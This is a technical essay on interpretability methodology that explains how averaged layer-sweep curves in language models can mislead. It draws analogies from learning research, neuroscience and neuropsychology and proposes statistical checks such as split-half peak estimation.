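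Animals that never respond distort the group curve in a different way. *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* (2014) found that a group average mixes the share of bees that learn at all, the trial on which they first respond and how consistently they respond afterwards. Most of the bees that ever responded did so on the second trial, after a single pairing of the signal with the reward, although the group curve suggested that bees need at least three trials to reach their final level. A flip-rate plateau has the same problem if some prompts never flip.

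Not every individual curve was a step. Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, fitted Weibull functions to the records of rats that had learned to approach a food magazine. Their responding often started late and then increased relatively gradually. An exponential growth in learning that had no visible effect until it crossed a threshold fitted each rat equally well, so a delayed onset in behaviour is compatible with learning that began on the first trial. Similarly, the logit difference may have been moving for several layers before the answer flips.

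### Ramps and steps in decision neurons

Neuroscientists had a harder problem because they couldn't see the individual curves directly. In a standard experiment, a macaque watches a cloud of moving dots, judges their overall direction and reports it by looking at one of two targets. Many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region involved in planning eye movements, respond to one of the targets. Averaged over trials, their firing rate ramps up before the monkey chooses that target and down before it chooses the other. Researchers had commonly interpreted this ramp as the gradual accumulation of evidence.

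In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) tested whether the ramp could be an average of steps. They fitted two models to the individual spikes of 40 LIP neurons. In the ramping model, the firing rate on each trial drifts up or down with random jitter, and stops if it reaches an upper limit. In the stepping model, the rate jumps once, at a random time, to a high or a low level. They compared the models with a score that balances fit against complexity.

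The stepping model fit better than the ramping model in 31 of the 40 neurons. The evidence was strong for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in 6. Both models matched the average firing rates reasonably well, with stepping explaining 94% of the variation and ramping 78%. They differed much more on the variance between trials, where stepping explained 40% and ramping did worse than a constant would have. When Latimer and colleagues aligned the trials at the estimated steps, the average firing rates were nearly flat before and after the jump, though the researchers acknowledged that this result alone could not rule out ramping.

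The result depended on the ramping model having an upper limit on firing rate but no lower one, as Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016) pointed out in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*. On trials where the rate drifted down, the model's rate kept falling towards zero, whereas the recorded neurons levelled off at around 10 spikes per second on average. Every late spike on such a trial therefore counted as evidence against ramping, even though it had nothing to do with how the rate had come down.

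To show how much this mattered, they simulated neurons that were built to ramp and ran Latimer and colleagues' own code on them. The code identified the ramps correctly, with one exception. But when they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same simulated rates, the code strongly favoured stepping. It had passed its original validation only because the test data lacked the late spikes that caused the error. The results from recorded neurons were consistent with this explanation. The code favoured ramping for five of the nine neurons whose low level was below 2 spikes per second, compared with four of the other 31.

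Zoltowski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, revised the ramping model by giving it a non-zero baseline and letting the firing rate flatten out as it rose. The revised model accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model did. But for many of those neurons the fitted jitter was large, which makes a ramp harder to distinguish from a step. They concluded that the two descriptions may be less distinct than their names imply.

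The dispute lasted so long because one neuron on one trial provides very little data. A neuron firing at 10 spikes per second produces about five spikes in half a second, and five irregularly spaced spikes are compatible with almost any smooth or sudden change in the underlying rate. The conclusion therefore depends on the models' assumptions. Layer sweeps provide better data because patching the same state into the same prompt gives the same result every time.

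In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded up to 203 LIP neurons at once, which let them combine many neurons on one trial instead of one neuron over many trials. They tried three ways of weighting the neurons. The first was fitted to ramps, which might have biased the result toward ramps, but the second followed the largest shared variation in the recordings, and the third averaged the neurons that responded to one of the targets. All three gave similar signals. On single trials, these signals wandered and gradually spread apart, as a random walk with drift would.

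They also compared the signals with a random walk, in which the variance across trials grows in proportion to time and the correlation between the values at an earlier time s and a later time t is √(s/t). The correlations in the recordings, after an adjustment for noise, were close to the predicted ones, and the variance grew steadily before it began to level off.

Neither statistic can rule out steps, though. Suppose each trial contains one step, up or down with equal probability, at a time chosen uniformly at random from the interval. The variance again grows in proportion to time, and the correlation is again √(s/t). The individual traces are better evidence, because a signal that steps once should stay near one of three levels rather than wander. Similarly, a covariance matrix can't always replace the single-prompt curves in a layer sweep.

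The recordings support gradual drift in the combined signal on single trials, but they don't fully settle what each neuron does. Combining neurons avoids averaging over trials but introduces an average over neurons. Latimer and colleagues had already pointed out that neurons that step at different times within one trial could add up to a ramp.

### Averaging patients with brain damage

Neuropsychologists argued over whether to average across patients at all. Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, argued for studying patients one at a time. Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017), in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, set out the assumptions behind this position: the mind consists of separate modules, local brain damage can impair one module while others keep working, all healthy people have roughly the same modules,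 and damage can remove or alter parts of the system but doesn't create new ones.

If healthy people share one system, a researcher can average their results to study it. But each patient may have lost something different, and only testing can show what. Averaging patients' results therefore assumes that their deficits are the same, which a common diagnosis doesn't guarantee. If the assumption is false, the mean may describe none of the patients.

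A researcher could test every patient thoroughly before averaging, but McCloskey asked in 1993 "what function would be served by aggregating the data over subjects" at that point. The mean is misleading if the patients differ and unnecessary if they are alike, since any one of them would have been enough.

Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989) were among those who defended group studies. In *The case against the case against group studies*, they rejected the choice between groups and single cases as unprofitable. They thought it more useful to ask how researchers should form categories that matter to a theory, and used agrammatism, a disorder in which speech loses much of its grammar, as their example.

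Others defended grouping on practical grounds. *The impact of different aetiologies on the cognitive performance of frontal patients* (2015) compared patients with frontal lobe damage from strokes or different types of tumour. It found no significant differences between the groups after accounting for age and earlier IQ, and concluded that combining them was unlikely to cause major distortion. That is a reasonable check on one source of variation, but groups with equal means can still contain very different patients.

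Schwartz and Dell (2010), in *Case series investigations in cognitive neuropsychology*, answered McCloskey's question more directly. In a case series, every patient takes the same tests, and the researcher keeps the individual scores and studies how they vary together. Some patterns exist only across patients. For example, people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, sometimes name a picture with a word related in meaning and sometimes with a string of sounds that isn't a word. Some patients made almost exclusively one kind of error, which had suggested two separate mechanisms. But in a series of 21 patients, mild cases mostly made errors of meaning and severe cases produced many non-words, which suggested that severity explained much of the difference. A larger series then found patients who named pictures poorly but produced far fewer non-words than their severity predicted,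 and the researchers revised their theory. A mean error rate would have hidden both the trend and the exceptions.

### What kind of claim needs what kind of data

Nickels, Howard and Best (2012), in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, explain why neither method can replace the other. If a theory permits only certain combinations of errors, one patient with any other combination is enough to challenge it, but testing a prediction that two types of error rise and fall together across patients requires more than one patient.

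Their example is the proposal that damage to the processing of speech sounds causes difficulty in reading made-up words. The two problems tend to occur together across patients, but a patient known as H.B., who was severely impaired on tasks with speech sounds, read made-up words with normal speed and accuracy. This case contradicts the stronger claim that the first problem necessarily causes the second. Nickels and colleagues add that such a case has to be robust and replicable, because a patient may have had a bad day or found another way to do the task.

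They also warn against treating every difference between patients as real. In one series, patients who started at zero named between 13% and 88% of the test words correctly after treatment, but the treatment's effect did not differ significantly between patients in a statistical test. Peak layers that vary from prompt to prompt need a similar test before anyone interprets them as different sites of computation.

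The same distinction determines when an averaged sweep is enough. An engineer who must steer every prompt at the same layer and wants the largest mean effect is asking a question about a population, which m(ℓ) answers even if the peaks are scattered. The claim that a model spreads its processing of each prompt over 15 layers is about every prompt, so a single prompt refutes it if its curve has a narrow peak that persists across repeated measurements with different donors. To find out whether longer prompts peak later, a researcher needs a separate curve for each of many prompts.

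## Rule out causes of breadth within a single prompt

A broad curve from one prompt can't be an artefact of averaging over prompts, but it doesn't show that the model computes something at every layer of the plateau. The layers may only be passing on a result from an earlier layer, or the patching and measurement methods may have widened a narrow peak. A few more runs on the same prompt can usually tell these cases apart.

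### Information in transit

Suppose the MLP at layer 10 retrieves the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle and adds it to the residual stream at the last token of the name. At layer 25, an attention head copies it to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Between those layers, the information stays in the stream unchanged. If the experimenter corrupts the name, restoring the clean state at its last token recovers the correct answer at any layer from 10 to 24. The curve is flat across those 15 layers, although the relevant work happens only at layers 10 and 25.

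The plateau can also begin before layer 10. A clean state from layer 5 doesn't contain the city, but it may contain the name, and layer 10 can still retrieve the city from that. If the name is a single token, restoring it at the first layer removes all of the corruption, so the plateau starts there. With a longer name, the last token holds only part of it until attention has brought in the rest. The plateau's left edge may therefore show when the model assembled the name rather than when it recalled the fact. Hase and colleagues similarly distinguish where representations carry a fact, which causal tracing shows, from where to intervene to change it.

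Steering can produce the same kind of plateau. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters 144 prompts of the form "Two months from January is". They shifted the state of the starting month towards another month, one layer at a time, using the difference between the two months' mean states. This changed the answer mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers. In the last third, shifting the final token towards a different answer worked instead. The switch was sharp, and it came at nearly the same depth in similar tasks about weekdays and clock times.

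Haim and McNamee interpret the switch as a transition from processing context to forming a prediction. That may be right, but the early plateau doesn't require two-thirds of the model to be working on the month. The month only has to remain at its own token until later tokens have read it, after which changing it has no effect. (Their curves are also averages over prompts.)

To test for transit, the experimenter can patch the attention and MLP outputs separately. Each MLP output contains only that layer's addition to the stream. In the Space Needle example, restoring MLP outputs one at a time would give a single peak at layer 10. Wen and colleagues ran this check in their prompt-injection sweep, and the result suggested transit.

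This test fails when many layers each add a little, because each output may have a negligible effect on its own. Meng and colleagues had this problem in GPT-2 XL and added a second test. They restored a clean state at the subject token but forced the later MLPs at that token to keep their outputs from the corrupted run. The answer should then recover only if the restored state already contains what those MLPs would have added. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring higher layers kept most of its effect. There was no such transition when they froze the attention outputs instead. The early part of the plateau therefore depends on MLPs in later layers, while in the later part the MLPs have mostly finished their computation at that token and attention has yet to read the result.

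They also plotted ten single-prompt traces. In the five that fit the usual pattern, restoring the state had a strong effect over a range of layers, and freezing the MLPs removed only the early part of that range. The other five show that the choice of token matters too. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and restoring "Electric" had no strong positive effect, so a sweep at the last token of the name would have missed the site. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeats the freezing test in GPT-J, where attention at the earliest layers has a strong effect at the last subject token. The paper attributes this effect to the model recognising a multi-token name, and concludes from the freezing test that attention there is not important for recalling the fact.

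### Windows that widen a peak

When restoring a single layer's output has little effect, many researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once and plot the result at the centre of the window. This spreads a narrow peak over the width of the window. Meng and colleagues used windows that ran from four layers below the plotted layer to five above it. If restoring layer 17 alone produced the whole effect, every window plotted from layer 12 to layer 21 would include it, and the curve would show a ten-layer plateau.

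In general, if restoring any part of a site is enough, a site k layers wide gives a plateau of k + w − 1 layers with a window of w:

| Window (layers) | Plateau from a one-layer site | Plateau from a ten-layer site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 |

A plateau that is as wide as the window and shrinks with it is an artefact of the window. The windows in use are large enough for this to matter. A ten-layer window covers 21% of GPT-2 XL's layers, and the five-layer window that Hase and colleagues used by default covers 18% of GPT-J's 28 layers.

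Shrinking the window can also make the effect too small to measure. Using noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, Zhang and Nanda patched each MLP layer of GPT-2 XL separately and found only a weak peak, at layer 15. They also added up the effects of neighbouring layers and compared the sum with the effect of patching the same layers together. The two would match if the layers acted independently, but the peak from joint patching was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

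Patching a window of layers can exaggerate a site's effect as well as make the site look wider. Zhang and Nanda suggest that this happens because the layers may jointly do something that none of them can do alone, or because restoring a whole block may stop corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers. The second would raise the curve even if the layers computed nothing jointly. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the effects are small. If a window is unavoidable, the experimenter can fix its lower edge and raise its upper edge one layer at a time. The effect should then jump once for a one-layer site and rise gradually for a site that needs contributions from ten layers.

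### Layers that repeat each other's work

A single-prompt curve can also be broad because several layers do similar work. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models use most of their depth this way, through what it calls ensemble averaging. Each layer roughly approximates the same transformation, and the errors partly cancel when the residual stream adds the layers' outputs.

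Most of their evidence is about how states change with depth. In Pythia-410m, a 24-layer model, each middle layer turned the state by a similarly small angle for 99.6% of tokens. They checked this token by token, so averaging did not create the evenness. Deeper models changed the state less per layer, and the part of the prediction error that depends on depth fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. This pattern fits redundancy, but layers that change the state by equal amounts may not matter equally for a particular answer.

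Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether the groups of effective layers grow with the depth of the model. They ran causal traces on six Pythia models, with between 6 and 36 layers, using the prompt "The space needle is in downtown" and measuring the probability of "Seattle". Five of the models gave "Seattle" almost no probability even on the clean prompt, so only Pythia-12B produced a usable result. Because one model can't show whether the groups grow with depth, Liu and colleagues compared its trace with published traces of three other models.

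The Pythia-12B curves come from one prompt and one fixed draw of noise, with one state restored at a time and no window. (Meng and colleagues used ten draws for each trace.) Because the curves aren't averages, scattered peaks can't explain their breadth. Restoring a state at any of the three subject tokens recovered the answer in an earlier group of layers, and restoring one at "downtown" did so in a later group. Within each group, the probability rose and fell across layers with no clear trend.

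Liu and colleagues take the fluctuation as a sign of redundancy, arguing that if one layer had produced the information and the others merely carried it, restoring any later state would give the same result. That inference is too strong, because they restored whole states at one token while the other tokens stayed corrupted. An early restoration leaves more layers in which attention can bring corrupted information back into the restored token. A late restoration comes after some attention heads have already read the corrupted version. The curve can therefore be uneven even if the later layers only carry the information, and measuring the effect as a probability exaggerates some of the differences. The trace shows that the effect was broad for this prompt, but not that several layers did the same work.

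Restoring the MLP outputs one at a time on the same prompt would be more informative. If ten layers contributed equally and independently to the logit difference, restoring each one would recover about a tenth of it. If nine of them only passed along the tenth's result, restoring any of those nine would recover nothing.

Removing layers in pairs gives further evidence. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports this test in GPT-2 small, using 1000 prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. Replacing the output of MLP 1 with an average lowered the logit difference between correct and incorrect endings by 0.374, and doing the same to MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, so each layer had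 partly compensated for the loss of the other. MLP 0 showed the opposite pattern. Removing it together with any one of the next three MLPs lowered the logit difference by 0.29 to 0.39 less than the sum. This would be expected if the later layers depend on MLP 0's output, since removing it already disables part of what they do.

### Measures with a ceiling

The choice of measure can also flatten a peak. The table shows a made-up sweep of one prompt with two possible answers. If the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's by d, the right answer's probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

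| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −2 | 3 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| Probability | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Log-probability | −2.13 | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −2.13 |
| Right answer? | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Layer 4 has by far the largest effect on the logit difference. The other three measures plateau across five layers because the right answer is already almost certain at layer 2, which leaves them no room to rise.

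Heimersheim and Nanda plotted several measures for a real sweep of one prompt about the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 medium. The logit difference rose modestly around layer 17, where the probability jumped. The log-probability levelled off after layer 17 and the probability after layer 18. The rank of the right answer jumped at about layer 15, when that answer overtook its last competitors, and showed none of the other changes. A reader would therefore place the important step at about layer 15 from the rank alone, but at about layer 17 from the probability alone.

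Probability can't fall below zero, so if the right answer has a probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, a harmful patch can lower the curve by at most 0.03, as Zhang and Nanda point out. Layers where patching hurts the right answer then look almost the same as layers where it has no effect, and a curve that should dip looks flat.

The logit difference avoids both limits, but it can also rise when a patch only damages the model. A corrupted prompt usually makes the model favour the wrong answer. Damage weakens that preference, which raises the logit difference without restoring anything. If this happens at many layers, the sweep shows a plateau. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately to see whether the right one rose or the wrong one fell.

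The experimenter can make all of these comparisons from the same runs if the logits are saved. Checking for a ceiling in the intervention itself requires new runs. A strong enough steering vector may push the output as far as it can go at every layer, and ROME's editing scores in GPT-J were above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Reducing the strength until even the best layer falls well short of the maximum can reveal a peak.

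### Interactions and compensation

The effect of patching one component depends on what the rest of the model is doing at the time. Vaidvanathan and colleagues make this precise by comparing the two directions of patching. Let Y be the output measure and M the component. Then

restoring effect = Y(corrupted run with clean M) − Y(corrupted run)

breaking effect = Y(clean run) − Y(clean run with corrupted M)

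The interaction term is the breaking effect minus the restoring effect. It is zero if M contributes the same amount whatever the other components are doing.

They measured both effects for the attention heads of GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified 26 heads that take part in this task. For each layer, the table gives the largest average effect of any one of those heads, measured in logit difference.

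| | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 2.58 | 0.82 |
| Breaking | 0.54 | 0.45 | 1.08 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 1.21 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Restoring gives a sharp peak at layer 9, and breaking gives a broad curve that is highest at layers 5 to 8. Both rows come from the same model and the same 1000 pairs of prompts, so different peak layers in different prompts can't be the whole explanation. Many of the earlier heads detect that "John" appears twice and pass this on. Restoring one of them does nothing, because the later heads still lack the other information they need, but breaking one disrupts the later heads that depend on it. The layer 9 head copies the name to the output, so restoring it helps a lot. Breaking it has an effect of only 0.29, because other heads make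 up for most of the loss.

This kind of compensation can turn a peak into a plateau. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backup components make up for about 70% of what a removed component contributed. Suppose layer 12 contributes 1.0 to the logit difference and has such backup, while each neighbouring layer contributes 0.3 and has none. Removing any one of these layers then lowers the logit difference by 0.3, so the ablation curve is flat.

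To find a backup, the experimenter can remove the suspected main component and repeat the sweep. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues removed the three main name-copying heads, the effect of breaking one backup head in layer 10 rose from 0.05 to 0.31. A head in layer 11 went from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But three of the four heads that most resembled the main ones hardly changed, so similar behaviour is not enough to identify a backup.

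Interactions also make a component's effect depend on the prompt, since the rest of the model is in a different state for each prompt. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the restoring effect across prompts was larger than the absolute value of its mean. Ten of those 22 means are within 0.05 of zero, so almost any variation would exceed them, but some important heads also vary substantially. One name-copying head in layer 10 had a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of about 1.05. But some interactions are consistent across prompts. In 860 of the 1000 pairs, removing all 144 of the model's heads did less damage than removing only the 26 that take part in the task.

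Choosing more similar prompts makes the interaction smaller. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that its size is at most

‖change in M‖ × ‖change in everything that bypasses M‖ × maximum curvature

where the curvature describes how far the later computation departs from a straight line. When the clean and corrupted prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two directions of patching ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. When all the names in the "John and Mary" sentences changed, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. An experimenter who gets a peak in one direction and a plateau in the other should therefore repeat both sweeps with a closer pair. A closer pair also tests less, though. If the corrupted prompt still repeats a name, the heads that detect repetition may not show up at all.

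More than one of these causes may broaden the same curve. It makes sense to recompute the measure first, since that needs no new runs, and then to remove any window before looking for transit or redundancy.

| Cause | Signature in one prompt's curve | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying | Whole states work over many layers, but single attention or MLP outputs work at only a few | Patch the outputs separately, then freeze later MLPs at their corrupted values |
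| Window | The plateau is about as wide as the window | Shrink the window to one layer, or compare it with the sum of single-layer effects |
| Redundancy | Several single outputs each have an effect | Remove the layers one at a time and then together |
| Measure or intervention at its ceiling | Probability or the answer is flat where the logit difference has a peak | Use the logit difference, check both answers and weaken the intervention |
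| Interaction or compensation | Restoring and breaking give curves of different shapes | Patch in both directions, try a closer pair of prompts, and remove suspected main components before repeating the sweep |

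## Measure each prompt's curve and test whether the peaks move

An experimenter who has a curve for each prompt can check whether the peak layer varies between prompts. It nearly always will, even if every prompt has the same underlying curve, because measurement error changes which of the 32 readings is highest. Peaks are therefore worth comparing only when the size of the errors is known. The experimenter should choose how to measure, repeat the measurement for each prompt, and estimate an error for every layer before looking for peaks.

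### Repeat each prompt with new donors

The experimenter should choose one token position and one output measure before seeing any curves, and use them for every prompt. Trying several positions and keeping the one with the clearest peak makes it more likely that the peak is due to chance.

Running the same patch twice gives the same number, so a repeat is informative only if something changes, most obviously the corruption. This can be a new draw of noise at the same strength or a new donor prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a component's effect is a random variable that depends on both the prompt and the corruption. When they patched the connections in GPT-2 small one at a time, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often close to half its mean. Each input had its own corruption,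 so this figure combines variation from the prompt with variation from the corruption. Separating them requires repeating the patch on the same prompt with different corruptions.

A run with a different noise strength is a separate experiment, not a repeat. Méloux and colleagues varied the strength from 0.01 to 5 and found that different connections became important.

A donor that leaves only a small gap between the clean and corrupted runs can dominate a prompt's mean recovery score, because each score is divided by that gap. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found this problem with a similar ratio, which measures how far part of a model departs from the behaviour of the whole. A perfect score is 0, and one prompt reached about 80. The worst scores came from prompts where the total effect was small, although the departure before division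 also tended to be small there. It is safer to average the effects and the gaps separately over the repeats, then divide one average by the other.

With R repeats of prompt i, the estimated curve and its standard error at each layer are

s̄_i(ℓ) = (1/R) Σ_r s_ir(ℓ)

SE_i(ℓ) = SD_r[s_ir(ℓ)] / √R

where s_ir(ℓ) is the effect in repeat r. The errors at different layers are usually correlated, because one donor supplies the whole sweep and a strong donor raises every layer. To compare two layers, the experimenter should take their difference within each repeat and calculate the standard error of those differences. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much pairing can help when comparing two language models on the same 164 programming problems. It cuts the standard error of the difference from 6% to 4%, and averaging repeated answers as well cuts it to 1 or 2%.

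### How noise imitates scattered peaks

Suppose 100 prompts all have the same flat curve, with a true effect of 0.30 at each of 32 layers, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard error of 0.15. The highest of 32 standard normal draws averages 2.07, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. Each prompt's highest estimate therefore averages 0.30 + 2.07 × 0.15 ≈ 0.61, about twice the true effect. This peak is equally likely to fall at any of the 32 layers, so the peak locations have a standard deviation of 9.2 layers.

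Averaging over 100 prompts shrinks the error tenfold, so the maximum of the averaged curve is only about 0.33. Dividing that maximum by the mean of the single-prompt maxima gives 0.54. There are no peaks in this example, but the noise-free formula for Gaussian peaks would interpret that ratio as scatter about one and a half times the width of a peak.

In Meng and colleagues' causal traces of GPT-2 XL, the same two maxima differed by 4.5 percentage points. If the true curve were flat, the highest of the 48 layer readings would be expected to exceed it by 2.23 standard errors, so a standard error of 2 points per reading could produce the whole gap. The real curve has a hump, so fewer layers are likely to give the highest reading, and the standard error would have to be larger to produce the same gap.

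The excess is smaller when errors are correlated across layers. If every pair of layers has error correlation ρ, the shared part of the error moves the whole curve up or down without moving its peak, and the excess falls to 2.07 × √(1 − ρ) standard errors. At ρ = 0.75, it is about half as large as with independent errors.

The excess is also smaller when the true curve has a shape. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies systems that keep the best-scoring of several proposed changes, gives a formula for how far the winner's score overstates its true effect:

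overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, h² is the share of their variance that is real, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are layers. If the effects at 32 layers have a standard deviation of 0.2 and half of the variance is real, the measured peak is about 0.21 too high. The formula treats the true effects as normal draws, which is only roughly right for a smooth curve.

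### Choose the peak on one half and measure it on the other

Splitting the repeats removes the inflation. The experimenter divides each prompt's repeats into halves A and B, with different donors in each, and then calculates

ℓ̂_i = the layer at which s̄_i^A(ℓ) is highest

h_i = s̄_i^B(ℓ̂_i)

The errors in half B did not affect the choice of layer, so h_i is an unbiased estimate of the effect at that layer. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the data. In the flat example, the mean of the h_i is 0.30, the correct value.

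A real peak appears in both halves of the data. Suppose the prompts have the narrow peaks of height 1 from the earlier 32-layer example, with centres spread evenly over layers 8 to 24, and the same errors. Each half has half as many repeats, so its standard error is 0.21. The layer chosen on half A is usually the true peak or its neighbour, and the mean height at that layer on half B is about 0.9.

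The held-out height may still be lower than the true maximum if the layer chosen using half A is the wrong one. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing the best treatment in a randomised experiment, distinguishes between an estimate's error relative to the true value of the chosen treatment and its error relative to the true value of the best treatment. Splitting removes only the bias in the first. On average, the true maximum lies between the held-out height and the ordinary maximum, so it makes sense to report both. An experimenter with too few repeats to split can at least call the ordinary maximum an upper bound, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does for layers it selects separately for each test dataset.

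A fairer comparison with the averaged curve chooses the shared layer in the same way. If ℓ̂ is the layer at which the averaged curve of half A is highest, the gain from choosing a layer for each prompt is

G = (1/N) Σ_i [ s̄_i^B(ℓ̂_i) − s̄_i^B(ℓ̂) ]

G is about 0 for the flat curves and nearly 0.7 for the scattered peaks. It is also the quantity that matters when deciding whether to steer each prompt at its own layer. A value near or below zero doesn't prove that the peaks coincide, because with few repeats the experimenter may choose each prompt's layer so badly that a shared layer works better even when the true peaks differ.

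### Build the aligned average from separate halves

Aligning noisy curves on their own peaks creates a peak in the average, even when the underlying curves are flat. In the flat example, the aligned average is 0.61 at the centre and 0.29 everywhere else, a spike one layer wide. Adding prompts smooths the average around the spike but does not shrink the spike itself, so a larger sample makes the artefact more convincing.

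Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, analyse a case of this. If someone shifts images of pure noise to match a portrait of Einstein as closely as possible and then averages them, the result resembles the portrait. They prove that the Fourier phases of the average, which carry the edges and contours, converge to the portrait's as the number of images grows. The effect was central to a dispute that began in 2013 over a published structure of an HIV molecule, when critics questioned whether the microscope images contained anything but noise. Selecting only the images that best match the portrait has a similar effect, so it is also risky to leave prompts without a clear peak out of an aligned average.

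The remedy is to find each peak on half A and average half B:

a(k) = (1/N) Σ_i s̄_i^B(ℓ̂_i + k)

where k is the distance from the chosen layer. For flat curves a(k) is flat. The backward curves of learning research lacked this protection, since the scores that set the alignment also went into the average.

Errors in the layer chosen as each prompt's peak make the held-out average too wide. If each prompt's curve has width σ and the errors in peak position have standard deviation δ, the aligned average has a width of about √(σ² + δ²). With σ = 1.5 and δ = 2, the width is 2.5 layers. A narrow average is good evidence of narrow curves, but a broad one could come from broad curves or badly located peaks. Prompts that peak near the first or last layer have no data on one side, so the plot should also show how many prompts contribute at each distance from the peak.

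### Split the variance of the peak layer

Let L_ir be the peak layer of prompt i in repeat r. The law of total variance splits its variance into two parts:

Var(L) = Var_i( E_r[L_ir] ) + E_i( Var_r[L_ir] )

The first term is the variance between prompts, and the second is the average variance within a prompt. Wang uses the same identity for test scores, where averaging repeated answers reduces only the variation within questions.

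The means of a few repeats still contain some within-prompt variation, which has to come off. If V is the variance of the prompts' mean peak layers and W is the average variance within a prompt, then

between-prompt variance ≈ V − W/R

In the flat example, W is about 85. With eight repeats, the prompts' mean peak layers have a variance of 10.7, so they appear to differ with a standard deviation of about 3.3 layers. Subtracting W/8, which is about 10.6, leaves almost no variance between prompts.

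The covariance across prompts between the peak layers from halves A and B gives another estimate. Averaging several repeats before locating each peak usually makes the positions more reliable, and independent errors in the two halves don't contribute to the covariance. Plotting one half's peak layers against the other's also helps, because a mean peak layer can be misleading. A prompt that peaks at layer 8 with half its donors and at layer 24 with the rest has a mean of 16, where there may be no effect.

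Variance within a prompt can reflect the model's behavior rather than measurement error. For a given prompt and donor, the curve is exact, so if narrow peaks move when the donor changes, the model may depend on different layers for different contrasts. Averaging over donors would then turn narrow peaks into a broad curve, just as averaging over prompts can. Plotting the repeats separately for a few prompts is worthwhile before treating their differences as noise.

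Positive between-prompt variance doesn't quite prove that the peaks move, either. Suppose every prompt has the same true curve, which peaks at layer 8, but some prompts' measurements are much noisier than others'. A prompt with little noise has a measured peak at layer 8 every time, while a very noisy prompt's measured peak can fall at any layer, with a mean of 16.5. The prompts then have different mean peak layers even though their true peaks are the same.

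### Simulate prompts that share one curve

A simulation can show how much apparent movement the actual noise would produce. The null hypothesis is that all prompts have the same curve apart from its height:

s*_ir(ℓ) = a_i · m(ℓ) + e*_ir(ℓ)

The experimenter estimates m(ℓ) from the averaged curve and a_i by fitting that curve to prompt i. To get the errors e*, the experimenter subtracts the prompt's mean curve from each of its R repeats, and the simulation draws from the resulting residual curves at random, with replacement. It should draw whole curves, to keep the correlations between layers, and only from the same prompt, so that noisy prompts stay noisy. Multiplying the residuals by √(R/(R − 1)) makes up for the variation lost when subtracting the mean.

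The experimenter then runs the entire peak-finding procedure on, say, 1000 simulated datasets and counts how many (k) have a between-prompt variance at least as large as that of the real data. The p-value is (1 + k)/1001.

Under this null, peaks fall at random positions along a plateau in m(ℓ). Genuine scattered peaks are also spread along the plateau, so the total variance of the peak layers may be the same in both cases. But genuine peaks appear at the same layers when the experimenter repeats the prompt, so the between-prompt variance or the held-out gain G is a much better test statistic.

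A small p-value means the prompts don't all share a curve that varies only in height. They may still have broad curves with different centres or widths, so the experimenter also needs the held-out aligned average to judge how wide the curves are. If the outcome is binary (flip or no flip), the simulation can't add errors to the curve and should instead draw 0s and 1s with the probabilities the null predicts.

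### Why paraphrases are not repeats

Repeating one text with new donors shows how precisely we know that text's curve, while paraphrasing it shows whether the curve depends on the wording. If the experimenter counts paraphrases as repeats, any effect of wording is added to the within-prompt variance, where it looks like noise and can hide real shifts in the peak between prompts. Averaging over paraphrases also makes a plateau ambiguous again, since it could reflect broad processing or peaks that differ between wordings.

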